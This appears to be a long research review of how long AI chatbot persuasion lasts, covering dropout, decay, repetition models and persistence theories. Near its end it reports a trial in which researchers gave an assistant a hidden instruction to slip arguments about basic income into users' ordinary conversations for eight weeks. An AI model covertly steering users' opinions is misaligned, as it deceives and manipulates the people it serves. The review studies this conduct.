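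### Losses in the studies that lasted for weeks

For an eight-week trial of stealth persuasion, Velez and colleagues emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters. About 7,100 started the first survey and 4,423 enrolled, or roughly one in 1,100 of the people invited. Four weeks later, the researchers excluded people who had stopped taking part and randomly assigned 3,160 of the rest. Removing unreliable participants before assignment was sensible because it couldn't make the groups differ.

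| | All registered voters in the three states | Invited | Assigned to a group | Answered the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 31% | 26% | 16% | 17% |
| Democrat | 39% | 43% | 52% | 51% |
| Voted in 2024 | 72% | 73% | 83% | 84% |

The participants were more Democratic and more likely to vote than the full group of people invited, and almost all of that difference arose before random assignment. If Republicans or non-voters would have reacted differently, the trial's results apply less well to the full group.

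Dropout after assignment seems to have done little to bias the comparison between groups. The final survey reached 81.2% of both the stealth and control groups, and 81.3% of the group that had one openly persuasive chat. The researchers also tested whether 20 characteristics, including age, party and earlier views on basic income, predicted dropout differently across groups, and found no sign that they did. They had planned to reweight the results if either check suggested a problem, but neither did.

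The stealth group became slightly less willing to keep using the platform, so some people may have been annoyed. A $10 payment for the final survey probably helped keep them in the study, an incentive that users don't have in ordinary life.

Attrition could still have left a hidden imbalance between the groups, and even a slight one could account for the stealth effect, which was only 0.034 SD. If 2 in every 100 respondents had effectively been replaced by people whose views were 2 SD away from those of the people lost, a group's average would shift by 0.04 SD. An imbalance of that size wouldn't change the conclusion that the effect was small, but we can be less sure that the effect was above zero. Attrition is hardly a concern for the immediate effect of the openly persuasive chat, because more than 99% of the people who began the final survey also answered the questions after the chat.

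The team's earlier test, in which a chatbot defended social media, is more vulnerable to dropout. Only 52% to 66% of participants answered each survey, and the rates differed between the groups by up to 1.5 percentage points. If answers follow a bell curve, Lee bounds for a gap of that size would extend about 0.06 SD either side of the estimate. The first effect, 0.17 SD, is too large for attrition to explain, but attrition could account for most or all of the effects from the fifth week onwards, which were only 0.03 to 0.08 SD.

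An Italian study of four weekly conversations kept a much larger share of the people invited. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) invited 2,545 people chosen to represent Italian adults aged 18 to 69. Of these, 814 completed all four conversations, and the researchers analysed 770 (30% of those invited) after checking data quality. These totals don't separate people who never started from people who quit after a week or two.

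The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four models and had no control group that received no persuasion, so the study doesn't estimate an overall persuasion effect that dropout could bias. Comparisons between the models could still be biased if one model caused more people to drop out than the others.

Dropout could also distort the evidence for the paper's main claim, that people who trust AI more are easier to persuade. If people who distrusted AI tended to quit unless they found the conversations convincing, those who remained would be unusually persuadable, and trust would seem to matter less than it does. Other patterns of quitting could exaggerate its importance. Results from the 770 people who finished shouldn't be taken to describe Italian adults in general, even though the sample invited was representative.

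### Losses during a single conversation

Few people leave during a short paid chat. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assignment in their 2025 experiments, with some evidence that the losses differed between conditions. Their main results stayed essentially the same when they filled in the missing answers with people's starting ratings, which assumes no change in attitude. With so few answers missing, this could hardly have changed the average effect, since assuming no change for 3.5% of people would lower an effect of 9.4 points to about 9.1.

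In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, 3.5% to 5.0% of participants dropped out. In two of the four experiments, people were more likely to leave when their partner was human. They may have tired of waiting, since elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write each reply and the AI took less than one second. Lee bounds on the AI's lead stayed above zero, so dropout can't explain why the AI seemed more persuasive.

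Lin and colleagues lost 6% of their participants in the United States, 10% in Canada and 11% in Poland between the first questions and the end of the session. They detected no difference between the groups in any country.

### People who did not come back

Far more people drop out before follow-ups. In the American election study, 84.3% of those who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot returned, compared with 83.6% of those who had talked to the pro-Trump one. Lin and colleagues found no sign that this small difference was more than chance. Still, candidate ratings cluster near 0 and 100, so losing nine extra people from one end of the scale could move a group's raw average by almost half a point. The gap that remained between the two groups was less than one point, so attrition is another reason not to rely on it.

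In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 follow-up, 69% of participants rated their policy views again after five to ten months. Return rates didn't differ between people who had talked to an AI and people who had talked to a human, and the AI's lead remained when the analysis used either reweighting or bounds to account for dropout. The study randomized each of a participant's conversations separately, so losing one participant often meant losing conversations from several conditions, which makes a serious imbalance less likely.

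Those checks support the AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points over humans, but they don't directly support its remaining effect of 1.9 points relative to the control group. Since the confidence interval for that effect starts at 0.4, a modest imbalance between the AI and control conditions could explain it.

The table gives return rates for the follow-ups on chatbots and newspaper opinion pieces. The last column assumes that people who didn't return shifted as much as everyone else at first but kept none of the shift. The figure for conspiracy beliefs comes from the researchers' own analysis, and the others are the return rate multiplied by the share of the shift that remained among people who returned.

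| What changed | Delay | Returned | Share of effect left among returners | Share left if non-returners kept nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | 86% | About 100% | 76% |
| Views after newspaper opinion pieces | 30 days | 69% | 50% | 35% |
| Policy views, GPT-4o | 1 month | Not in the main text | 36% to 42% | Unknown |
| Candidate preference | 6 weeks | 84% | 26% | 22% |
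| Policy views, AI persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 69% | 14% | 10% |
| Democrats' warmth towards Republicans | 1 week | 84% | 11% | 9% |
| Willingness to support refugees | 2 weeks | 94% | 77% | 72% |
| Judgments of immoral acts | 2 weeks | 89% | 120% | 106% |
| Deontological leaning | 2 weeks | 78% | 58% | 45% |
| Utilitarian leaning | 2 weeks | 78% | 82% | 64% |
| Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | 87% | 100% | 87% |

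For the doorstep conversations in Miami, between 77% and 86% of the voters who had come to the door answered each later survey.

Dropout is unlikely to overturn the findings of heavy decay. For half of the AI's effect on policy views to have lasted across all participants, the effect on those who didn't return would have to have grown to about 130% of its original size. For Democrats' warmth towards Republicans, it would have to have grown to about 250%. People who skip a survey may differ from people who answer it, but it is hard to see why the effect would have grown in them while it faded in everyone else.

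The lasting change in conspiracy beliefs also holds up fairly well under the cautious assumption. In the small studies of moral judgments, sampling error is a bigger problem than attrition.

The one-month result for GPT-4o is harder to judge without a return rate. If 80% of participants returned and the rest kept none of their attitude shift, 40% retention among those who returned would mean 32% overall. If only half returned, overall retention would be 20%.

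## Why do some shifts last while others fade?

Psychologists have proposed several explanations, but no chatbot experiment has tested any of them properly. The results so far best fit the idea that attitude changes last longer when people think hard about the arguments. The evidence for this is weak because most of it comes from comparing experiments that also differed in other ways.

### Four explanations

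The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the best-known explanation, the elaboration likelihood model. "Elaboration" means weighing a message's arguments, asking questions and coming up with objections. Petty and Cacioppo call this the central route to persuasion. People who pay little attention take the peripheral route and rely on shortcuts, such as whether the speaker sounds like an expert. Both routes can change an attitude, but changes made through the central route should last longer.

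Some shifts might fade because people forget the arguments that persuaded them. If a woman supports nuclear power because a chatbot told her how few people it kills, she may drift back to her old view once she forgets the figure. If forgetting is the cause, people who remember the arguments should stay persuaded for longer, and reminders should help shifts last.

People might also update their opinion with each argument they hear and then forget the argument, much as someone can remember disliking a film without remembering the plot. Psychologists call this online processing. It would allow a shift in attitude to last even after people forget what persuaded them.

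Sleeper effects, in which persuasion grows after a delay, may also occur when people distrust the source of a message. A soldier who watches an army propaganda film may dismiss it at first because the army made it. Later he may remember the film's claims without connecting them to the army, and find them more convincing.

### Does more thinking make persuasion last?

Conversation is an obvious way to make people think, because they have to reply. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue against Americans' views on immigration or on teachers' politics in the classroom. Some participants read a single generic message, and some read one tailored to their traits and beliefs. Others had a six-turn conversation in which the model argued with them directly, or a "motivational interview" in which it encouraged them to find their own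 reasons for changing their position.

Most of the approaches moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The direct conversation did no better than the generic message, and the motivational interview was often the weakest, although the researchers had expected these two kinds of conversation to work best.

This result may still be compatible with the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which conversations were 41% more persuasive than a written message for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5. Over a message that shifts attitudes by 3 points, an advantage of that size would be only 1.2 to 1.6 points, and Argyle's team could reliably detect only differences above about 1.5 points.

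We can't learn much about persistence from either result. Argyle and colleagues measured attitudes only once after the conversation, but the elaboration likelihood model also includes a prediction about what happens later. A message and a conversation could have the same effect on the day and very different effects a month later. Hackenburg's team surveyed people again after a month, but in their main text they report retention only for the conversations. We would need the figure for the written message to know whether talking made the change last longer or only made it larger.

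The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues come closer to a test. Their AI persuaders replied almost instantly and wrote 294 words at a time on average, while the elite human debaters were much slower and wrote 54. The researchers reasoned that these long, fast messages may have left people less chance to examine the claims and think of objections. If so, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans', but the AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans kept 5% of theirs.

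This is only mild evidence against the model. The human figure is so uncertain that the humans may have kept the larger share. It is also unclear whether people thought less when they talked to the AI. They could take up to four minutes over each reply, plenty of time to read 294 words. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, participants rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it.

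People also seem not to have examined the claims closely. Whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were false. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may have treated the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which would be peripheral persuasion. They also suggest that each claim may have persuaded people a little more, or that more claims gave people more chances to hear one that suited them.

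The slowed-down AI would allow a fairer comparison, because the persuader would be an AI in both conditions. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. If hearing too many claims stops people from thinking, the slower version should have kept a larger share of its effect, but the main text doesn't report that share separately.

### The evidence or the messenger?

Chatbots might also persuade people through other shortcuts, perhaps by seeming neutral or friendly. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this in *Just the Facts* by taking the conversation that had reduced conspiracy beliefs in 2024 and changing one feature at a time.

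| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| AI informs instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| AI writes about half as much | 13.8 |
| Participants know beforehand that the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI persuades without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence was detectably worse than the original, although the experiment could have missed differences smaller than about 6 points. In that version, the model used stories, analogies and appeals to empathy, such as asking people to think about the victims of 9/11. In a second experiment, a single message tailored to the participant's theory had about 79% of the full conversation's effect (plausible range 58% to 101%).

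People therefore seem to have responded mainly to the evidence, as they would on the central route. That could explain why the change lasted for two months in the 2024 experiment. But in the new experiments, researchers measured belief only right after the conversation, so the results help explain why the effect was large but not why it lasted. To find out whether evidence also makes the change last, researchers would have to follow up the people who heard no evidence and see whether their 3.8-point change faded faster.

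Evidence also isn't enough to make a change last, as the heavy fading in the 2026 experiments on policy views showed.

### Kidney markets over eighteen weeks

In a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Durable attitude change using active processing*, Sheen (2025) set out to show that conversation produces lasting attitude change because it makes people engage with arguments.

In the first experiment, 632 Americans rated their attitude to a legal market in kidneys on a nine-point scale. Most of them spent about four minutes with GPT-3.5, which argued for legalisation in one of four ways: by appealing to overall benefits (utilitarian), moral duties (deontological) or emotion, or by telling a story (narrative). A control group wrote a paragraph about their own views instead. Participants rated kidney markets again in the same session and after one, seven and eighteen weeks. At eighteen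 weeks, 350 of them were still responding.

The table shows how far each group had moved from its first rating, in standard deviations of people's changes. An asterisk marks changes that were distinguishable from zero.

| Argument | Right after | 1 week | 7 weeks | 18 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.47* | 0.37* | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Deontological | 0.28* | 0.27* | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Emotional | 0.23* | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
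| Narrative | 0.52* | 0.34* | 0.22* | 0.24 |

Sheen's experiment gives no good reason to think that the effects of stories last longer than those of other arguments. Sheen reports that only narrative arguments were still effective at seven weeks, but this means only that theirs was the one statistically significant effect. At 0.22, it was barely different from the others, at 0.19 and 0.18, and a direct test found no sign that the groups had moved by different amounts (p = 0.77). The narrative effect had also fallen by more than half since the conversation, while the emotional one had fallen by about a fifth.

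These figures compare people with their own earlier ratings. Sheen also compared everyone who had talked to the chatbot with the control group, which is a better test of the chatbot's effect. The difference was clear right after the conversation and one week later, but it was no longer distinguishable from zero after seven or eighteen weeks.

At eighteen weeks, the chatbot group had moved 0.36 points further than the control group, and the reported test implies a margin of error of about 0.49 points either way. The initial difference was roughly 0.6 points, so the effect may have lasted in full or disappeared entirely.

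The second experiment used GPT-4o and added free trade as a topic. The chatbot explained either why the participant's own party favoured the policy or why the opposing party was against it. Right after the conversation, the difference from the control group was 0.36 SD among 867 participants. Among the 678 who returned a week later, it was 0.13 SD and no longer distinguishable from zero. Sheen had expected kidney markets to be the easier topic, because few people have thought about them before, but found no difference between the two topics.

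Sheen attributes the lasting changes to the active thinking that conversation requires. The experiments can't test this, because no group read the same arguments without having a conversation.

### Do people have to remember the arguments?

A week after the second experiment, Sheen asked participants how vividly they remembered the exchange and to write down a specific argument from it. People with more vivid memories had changed their attitudes slightly more since before the conversation (a correlation of 0.12, where 1 is perfect). How accurately they remembered the argument had no detectable correlation with attitude change (−0.01).

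The result for accuracy counts against the idea that people stay persuaded only while they remember the arguments, and fits the idea of a running judgment. But one written argument is a crude measure of what someone remembers. Vividness is even harder to interpret, because people may remember a conversation vividly because it changed their minds. Both correlations also use the total change since before the conversation, which combines the size of the initial shift with how much of it lasted.

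Researchers can avoid the question of which came first by reminding a randomly chosen group of people. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) did this in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, as part of five experiments with 11,759 participants. They tried to "inoculate" people against misinformation by warning them about it and teaching them to recognise how it misleads.

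In the final experiment, participants watched a short video about manipulative emotional language. Nine days later, some watched a second "booster" video. The researchers then tested how well people could tell manipulative social media posts from neutral ones. The first video's effect was 0.30 SD at the start, and the table shows the effect after 29 days.

| Booster | Effect after 29 days | Extra points on a memory test |
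|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 SD | |
| Reminder that misinformation is a threat | 0.26 SD | 0.20 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| The original video again | 0.25 SD | 0.66 |
| New explanation of the technique, without the warning | 0.44 SD | 0.54 |

Maertens and colleagues conclude that memory is the main predictor of how long inoculation lasts. The new explanation, designed to strengthen memory, worked well. But rewatching the original video improved people's memory at least as much and barely improved their ability to spot manipulation, which suggests that memory isn't the only factor.

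In the team's first experiment, which used a written message about climate science, people who read the message again after eight days showed an effect of 0.48 SD at the end of the month, compared with 0.28 SD for people who read it once. That difference was not statistically significant, so this result is also unclear.

Memory probably matters more for inoculation than for persuasion. People who forget how a manipulative technique works will struggle to spot it, but they can keep opposing a policy long after they forget why.

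The researchers also found signs that quizzing people right after the lesson helped its effects last. This makes it a little more plausible that survey questions prolong the effects of chatbot conversations, though rating an opinion isn't the same as taking a quiz.

### Do people forget that they distrusted the source?

Researchers first observed the sleeper effect during the Second World War, when they surveyed American soldiers either five days or nine weeks after showing them an army propaganda film. The film's effect on opinions was larger after nine weeks. In later experiments, people whose attitudes had shifted could still name the untrustworthy source, so psychologists proposed that people remember the source but stop associating it with the message.

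The sleeper effect proved so hard to reproduce that some reviewers in the 1970s advised researchers to give up on it. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined the available experiments and found that it does occur, but only when the message and the reason for distrusting it both have a strong initial impact. The effect is larger when people are able and motivated to think about the message, and when they learn the reason for distrusting it after they receive it.

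Most chatbot experiments don't meet these conditions, because participants don't distrust the chatbot much. In *Just the Facts*, telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, participants didn't know whether they were talking to an AI. No chatbot study has convincingly shown persuasion growing after the conversation, not even the Hong Kong study of moral judgments that reported growth.

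Distrust somewhat reduces the immediate effect. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand pooled three experiments with 2,594 participants, conspiracy belief fell by about 2 points more for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. If there is a sleeper effect, distrustful people should partly catch up over the following weeks. One of the three experiments measured belief again after two months, so the researchers could check whether this happened.

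Debriefing might also produce a sleeper effect. In the 2025 British experiment, attitudes could have dropped when researchers debriefed participants after the second rating, then partly recovered over the next month as participants forgot the debriefing. The surveys would have missed the drop and recorded only the net loss. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* describes a similar problem with warnings on fake news, where readers may remember the story but forget why they shouldn't believe it.

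### Which explanation fits best?

The elaboration likelihood model fits the widest range of results. It can explain the lasting effects of the 2024 conspiracy conversations and the doorstep conversations in Miami, both of which had people reflect on their own reasons or experiences. It also fits Coppock's finding that new information tends to have longer-lasting effects than a change of emphasis.

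None of these comparisons separately measures how much thinking people did, so almost any result can be explained afterwards by assuming that people thought hard if the effect lasted and didn't if it faded. People who spent a quarter of an hour discussing housing policy with a well-informed AI were presumably thinking too, yet most of their shift disappeared.

A running judgment would explain why accurate memory made no difference in Sheen's experiment, but it can explain why political shifts fade so much only if something moves the judgment back. New arguments might do that. People hear about housing and immigration constantly, while someone who has stopped believing that the moon landing was faked may not hear a new argument for it for years. This could explain why conspiracy beliefs stayed changed and policy views didn't, even without any difference in thought or memory. This explanation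 is speculative because the chatbot studies didn't track what participants heard between surveys.

One experiment could separate several of these explanations. Researchers would give some people a set of arguments in conversation and others the same arguments as text, then ask everyone to list the thoughts they had. A week later they would remind a random half of each group of the arguments, and after a few months they would survey everyone again. If thinking about the arguments makes persuasion last, the format that prompted more thoughts should keep a larger share of its effect. If remembering them makes it last, people who got the reminder should keep more of the effect in both formats.

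## What would repeated conversations add up to?

Suppose a conversation moves someone by 10 percentage points and 40% of that shift survives a month. If the person has a similar conversation every month, the total shift will level off at about 17 points. This simple model assumes that every conversation adds the same amount and that the same share of the total survives until the next one. It gives plausible answers for monthly conversations but absurd ones for daily conversations, so at least one of its assumptions must be wrong.

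### The simplest model

Call the shift from each conversation d and the share that survives until the next conversation r. Right after the first conversation, the total shift is d. By the second, it has shrunk to dr, and the new conversation brings it to d + dr. After n conversations:

total = d + dr + dr² + … + dr^(n−1)

Multiplying this sum by r and subtracting the result from the original sum cancels everything except d − dr^n. Dividing by 1 − r then gives:

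total = d(1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

As the conversations continue, r^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches d/(1 − r).

If each monthly conversation adds 10 points (d = 10) and 40% of the total shift remains a month later (r = 0.4), the totals after the first four conversations are 10, 14, 15.6 and 16.2 points. The 40% is roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025. The total approaches a limit of 10/0.6, or about 16.7 points, at which the person loses 10 points between conversations and the next conversation restores them.

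The total also falls to 6.7 points just before each new conversation, so researchers who surveyed people then would measure less than half the effect they would measure right after it.

For weekly conversations, r is the share of the shift left after a week. If the shift fades at a constant rate and 40% is left after a month, about 81% is left after a week and 97% after a day.

| | Share left at the next conversation | After 2 conversations | After 4 | After 12 | Limit |
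|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 40% | 14 pp | 16 pp | 17 pp | 17 pp |
| Weekly | 81% | 18 pp | 30 pp | 48 pp | 53 pp |
| Daily | 97% | 20 pp | 38 pp | 102 pp | Over 330 pp |

### Why weekly conversations wouldn't move people 50 points

Someone who starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 can rise by only 50 points, so she cannot reach the weekly limit, and no one can reach the daily figures. The error in the model is the assumption that d stays at 10 no matter how many conversations came before.

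One reason d must shrink is that ratings can't go above 100. Suppose each conversation instead moves people a fifth of the way from their current rating to 100. The first still takes someone from 50 to 60, but later ones move them less because they start closer to 100. The total shift from weekly conversations then levels off at 28 points instead of 53, and the shift from monthly ones at 15 instead of 17. The limit hardly matters for monthly conversations because most of each shift has faded before the next one.

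Later conversations on a topic also repeat earlier arguments. If each weekly conversation has half the effect of the one before, the total shift peaks at about 13 points in the second and third weeks and is below 4 by the tenth, so the person drifts back towards her starting view even though the conversations continue. Alternatively, a repeated argument might only restore what she has forgotten, and each conversation would then bring her back to 10 points but no higher.

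The weekly estimate is also uncertain because, when r is close to 1, a small error in r causes a large error in the limit. If 90% of a shift survived each week instead of 81%, the limit would be 100 points. Nobody has measured one-week retention for the British policy conversations, so the 81% figure relies on the assumption that shifts fade at a constant rate.

Chatbots may also rarely try to persuade someone on the same topic every week. Even with a chatbot instructed to bring up basic income, Velez and colleagues counted only about 1.2 conversations per person in eight weeks in which it argued for its assigned side.

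### What a small lasting residue could do

In the 2026 follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, 14% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. If that remainder never fades and each conversation adds its own, the total shift is limited only by the end of the attitude scale.

The table applies the three decay curves described earlier to monthly conversations that each shift attitudes by 10 points. Under all three, about 40% of a shift remains after a month, but only the curve with a lasting floor makes part of it permanent.

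| Monthly conversations | Constant rate | Slowing rate | Lasting floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 pp | 10 pp | 10 pp |
| 2 | 14 pp | 14 pp | 14 pp |
| 6 | 17 pp | 23 pp | 21 pp |
| 12 | 17 pp | 33 pp | 29 pp |
| 24 | 17 pp | 45 pp | 46 pp |

The curves predict the same total shift after two conversations, but very different totals after two years of them. The total can keep growing even if no part of each shift is permanent, because shifts that follow the slowing curve fade so gradually that the effect is nearly the same.

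These totals don't include any shrinking of d, so they are closer to upper limits than to forecasts. They also depend on the share that remained in 2026, which could be anywhere from 3% to 26%. If that share were permanent and accumulated across conversations, the lasting part alone after 24 conversations would be 7 points at the low end and 62 at the high end.

The lasting shifts from repeated conversations may not add up. Someone who still rates nuclear power 1.4 points higher months later may do so because she remembers one good argument, and hearing it again wouldn't necessarily raise her rating by another 1.4 points. The follow-up can't show whether the shifts add up because the researchers didn't compare people who had discussed the same policy once with people who had discussed it many times.

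### Repeating the same message

Psychologists have tested directly whether d shrinks with repetition. Cacioppo and Petty (1979) had people hear a persuasive message one, three or five times in a row, then rate their agreement and list the thoughts they'd had. Agreement was highest after three hearings. Objections fell and then rose, and thoughts unrelated to the topic became steadily more common. The number of arguments people could recall was unrelated to how much they agreed, and Sheen later found much the same with chatbot conversations.

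According to a summary of the experiments in FIU's *Repeated Messages*, hearing a message a few times gives people more chance to appreciate its arguments, but hearing it many times makes them bored or resentful. That is plausible for five hearings in one sitting, but five conversations over five months should be much less tiresome, and a chatbot can vary what it writes.

Later research complicates the explanation. Claypool and colleagues (2004) describe experiments by Garcia-Marques and Mackie in which people heard a message against government controls on acid rain up to five times. Repetition made them analyse the message less. If people scrutinise familiar arguments less, a weak argument might be more persuasive the third time they hear it than the first.

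The peak also comes later for some kinds of message. *Advertising Repetition* (Schmidt and Eisend, 2015), a meta-analysis of advertising experiments, found that attitudes were most favourable after about ten exposures. So d probably falls with repetition, but we can't estimate from a single study how fast it falls for conversations.

Repetition may also raise r, the monthly retention rate. In *The effects of message repetitions on immediate and delayed attitude change*, Johnson and Watkins (1971) played people a message either once or five times and measured their attitudes immediately and four weeks later. The change lasted better among people who heard it five times, particularly when the source was credible. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, the panel study of climate messages, also found that repetition made attitude change last better. In the simple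 model, raising r from 40% to 60% raises the limit from 17 points to 25, so an increase in r could offset much of the fall in d.

Repeating a message does not always change attitudes. In *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time*, researchers varied how many advertisements about distracted driving people saw each day for nearly two weeks. The ads made people think more about the subject and resist the message more, and anger rose with each exposure, but there was no detectable effect on attitudes. Most people presumably already disapproved of texting while driving, which would have left little room for persuasion.

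An average attitude that stays flat over several weeks could mean that nobody is changing or that two groups are moving apart. *Lessons learned*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, describes an experiment in which 845 people repeatedly saw messages about climate change. Repetition made the messages more persuasive to people who were already favourable and less persuasive to people who weren't.

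### Repetition and belief in factual claims

Repeating a claim can make it seem truer, even without an argument. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repeated statements seemed truer than new ones by 0.37 SD (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), after a correction for small studies' tendency to report large effects.

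Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, tested many more repetitions than usual. They showed people trivia statements, such as one about the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, up to 27 times in one session. A week later, the participants rated how true these statements and some new ones were.

The more often people had seen a statement, the truer it seemed, but the gains shrank quickly. The relationship was logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of repetitions adds roughly the same amount, and going from 10 repetitions to 20 adds about as much as going from one to two. On this pattern, belief keeps growing, but it soon grows too slowly for most studies to detect.

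All the repetitions took place on one day, so the experiment shows how d shrinks but not how belief builds up when people have time to forget. The statements were also obscure facts that participants had no reason to dispute. Hassan and Barber describe an earlier study in which a newspaper article repeated, up to seven times, the claim that microcredit reduced poverty in emerging nations. Readers noticed that somebody was trying to persuade them, which made them believe the claim less. A chatbot that mentions the same political claim every day might reduce belief in it for the same reason.

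### Competing messages

The simple model assumes that people hear only one side between conversations. Suppose that someone instead talks to a chatbot that argues for nuclear power one month and to one that argues against it the next, and so on. With the same 10-point shifts and 40% retention, she will end up 7 points towards whichever side she heard last:

10 − 0.4 × 7.1 ≈ 7.1

The exchange never builds up in either direction. If she heard both sides on the same day, the effects would cancel out.

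People don't always follow the latest message, though. In *Counter-Framing Effects*, Chong and Druckman used an experiment that ran over time to study frames (ways of presenting an issue that stress one side's concerns) and the counter-frames opponents use in reply. They found that people motivated to form strong opinions from the first frame tended, under some conditions, to defend those opinions against the counter-frame. For these people, the order of the conversations could matter long after the first one.

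People also choose much of what they hear. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, let participants in a study of health care policy choose their own information, as they would in ordinary life. The results were very different from those of earlier experiments in which researchers had decided what everyone read. So what a person reads and watches between conversations could matter as much as the conversations.

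### A month of the other side's news

Broockman and Kalla, who ran the doorstep study in Miami, tested much heavier exposure by paying regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for four weeks before the 2020 presidential election. They told Picot in an interview in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and little CNN, then offered a random group $15 an hour. To get paid, people had to pass quizzes about the programmes, and on average they answered 12.4 of 15 questions correctly.

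According to *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022), the 763 participants had been watching about 14 hours of Fox a week. Those paid to watch CNN averaged 5.8 hours of it a week, or roughly 23 hours in total.

Three days after the payments ended, the paid group thought COVID-19 was more important than the control group did, was more supportive of voting by mail, and rated Donald Trump 3 points lower on a feeling thermometer. The researchers found no effect on how people voted, and attitudes to policing, race and climate change were largely unchanged.

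Three points is very little for 23 hours of television. In Lin and colleagues' study, eight-minute chats opened a gap of about the same size between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups. The comparison is rough because the outcomes and participants differed, and CNN wasn't trying to argue each viewer out of supporting Trump. Still, the result is evidence against any model in which every hour of exposure adds the same amount.

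Two months later, participants had returned almost completely to their old viewing habits and opinions. Their new views may have faded on their own, or watching Fox again may have reversed them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because almost everyone went back to Fox. It also can't rule out a small lasting effect. If 14% of a 3-point shift remained, that would be 0.4 points, far too little to detect in a sample of this size.

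An experiment in China had a very different result from the CNN study. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave people access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone had little effect, but people who were temporarily encouraged to read uncensored news kept reading it after the encouragement ended, and their knowledge, beliefs and attitudes changed persistently. Their new attitudes may have lasted because, unlike the participants in the CNN study, they kept up the new reading habit, although the countries and the news were also very different.

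Cable companies gave Fox News different channel numbers in different places, and more people watch channels with low numbers. Researchers can therefore study exposure over many years by comparing places that are otherwise similar. PsyPost's *Fox News exposure linked to Republican gains in elections over two decades* describes a study covering 2000 to 2020, which included survey answers from more than 661,000 Americans and found that places with greater exposure shifted to the right.

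*Media and Intraparty Ideological Movements* (Li and Martin, 2025) used channel positions to study Fox's effect on the Tea Party, a conservative movement within the Republican Party. Fox had no noticeable effect on the size of Tea Party rallies in early 2009, but later in the 2009–2010 election cycle it increased donations to Tea Party candidates and primary votes for them. Fox's influence may have built up with exposure, but attending a rally is a different act from donating or voting, and both Fox's coverage and the campaigns changed over those months.

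### Plateau, growth or return

Repeated conversations could produce three broad patterns. The table describes each one as the difference between a group that has persuasive conversations and a control group that has neutral ones.

| Pattern | While the conversations continue | After they stop | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | The effect rises, then levels off | It fades | Each conversation only replaces what has faded |
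| Growth | The effect is still rising after many conversations | More remains than after one conversation | Each conversation leaves a lasting residue |
| Return to the start | The effect may rise, level off or shrink | Nothing detectable remains | People tire of the arguments, hear the other side or resume old habits |

An effect that will level off looks at first like one that will keep growing. In the simple model, the effect of monthly conversations reaches 90% of its limit by the third conversation, but the effect of weekly conversations takes 11 weeks to reach 90% of its own. A steady rise over a four-week study would be consistent with either pattern. To distinguish them, researchers would have to continue the study until the effect levelled off, or randomly assign people to different numbers of conversations and survey everyone some months after the last one.

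Surveying people just before and just after each conversation would show whether the shift that lasts until the next conversation is growing, or whether people repeatedly shift and then fall back. Researchers would also need a control group. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) presents the data from the Italian study of weekly conversations, but the study had no control group, so a trend in people's answers could have come from the chatbots, the news or the repeated questions.

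## What happened when people used a chatbot for weeks?

In a trial with 3,160 American voters, an assistant that slipped arguments about universal basic income into ordinary conversations for eight weeks moved attitudes by 0.034 SD. One openly persuasive chat on the same subject moved them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. Most people encountered the slipped-in arguments rarely or never, so the trial is good evidence of how seldom a chatbot gets the chance to raise a particular policy, but much weaker evidence of what happens when someone hears the same case repeatedly.

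In other trials, lasting from five days to four weeks, people grew closer to a chatbot or became more willing to take personal problems to one. None of these trials shows that such feelings about a chatbot make it better at changing people's minds on other subjects.

### An assistant with a hidden instruction

Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot platform, with web search, voice conversations and a phone version, so that people could use it much as they would ChatGPT. They asked participants who already used another assistant to provide a document describing their preferences, so the new chatbot could follow them.

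For the first four weeks, the assistant had no instructions about basic income. The researchers paid participants to complete weekly tasks on the platform, such as planning a trip, checking a political claim or looking up economic data. Average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Participants knew the assistant fairly well when the persuasion started in August 2026, which is rare in a standard persuasion experiment.

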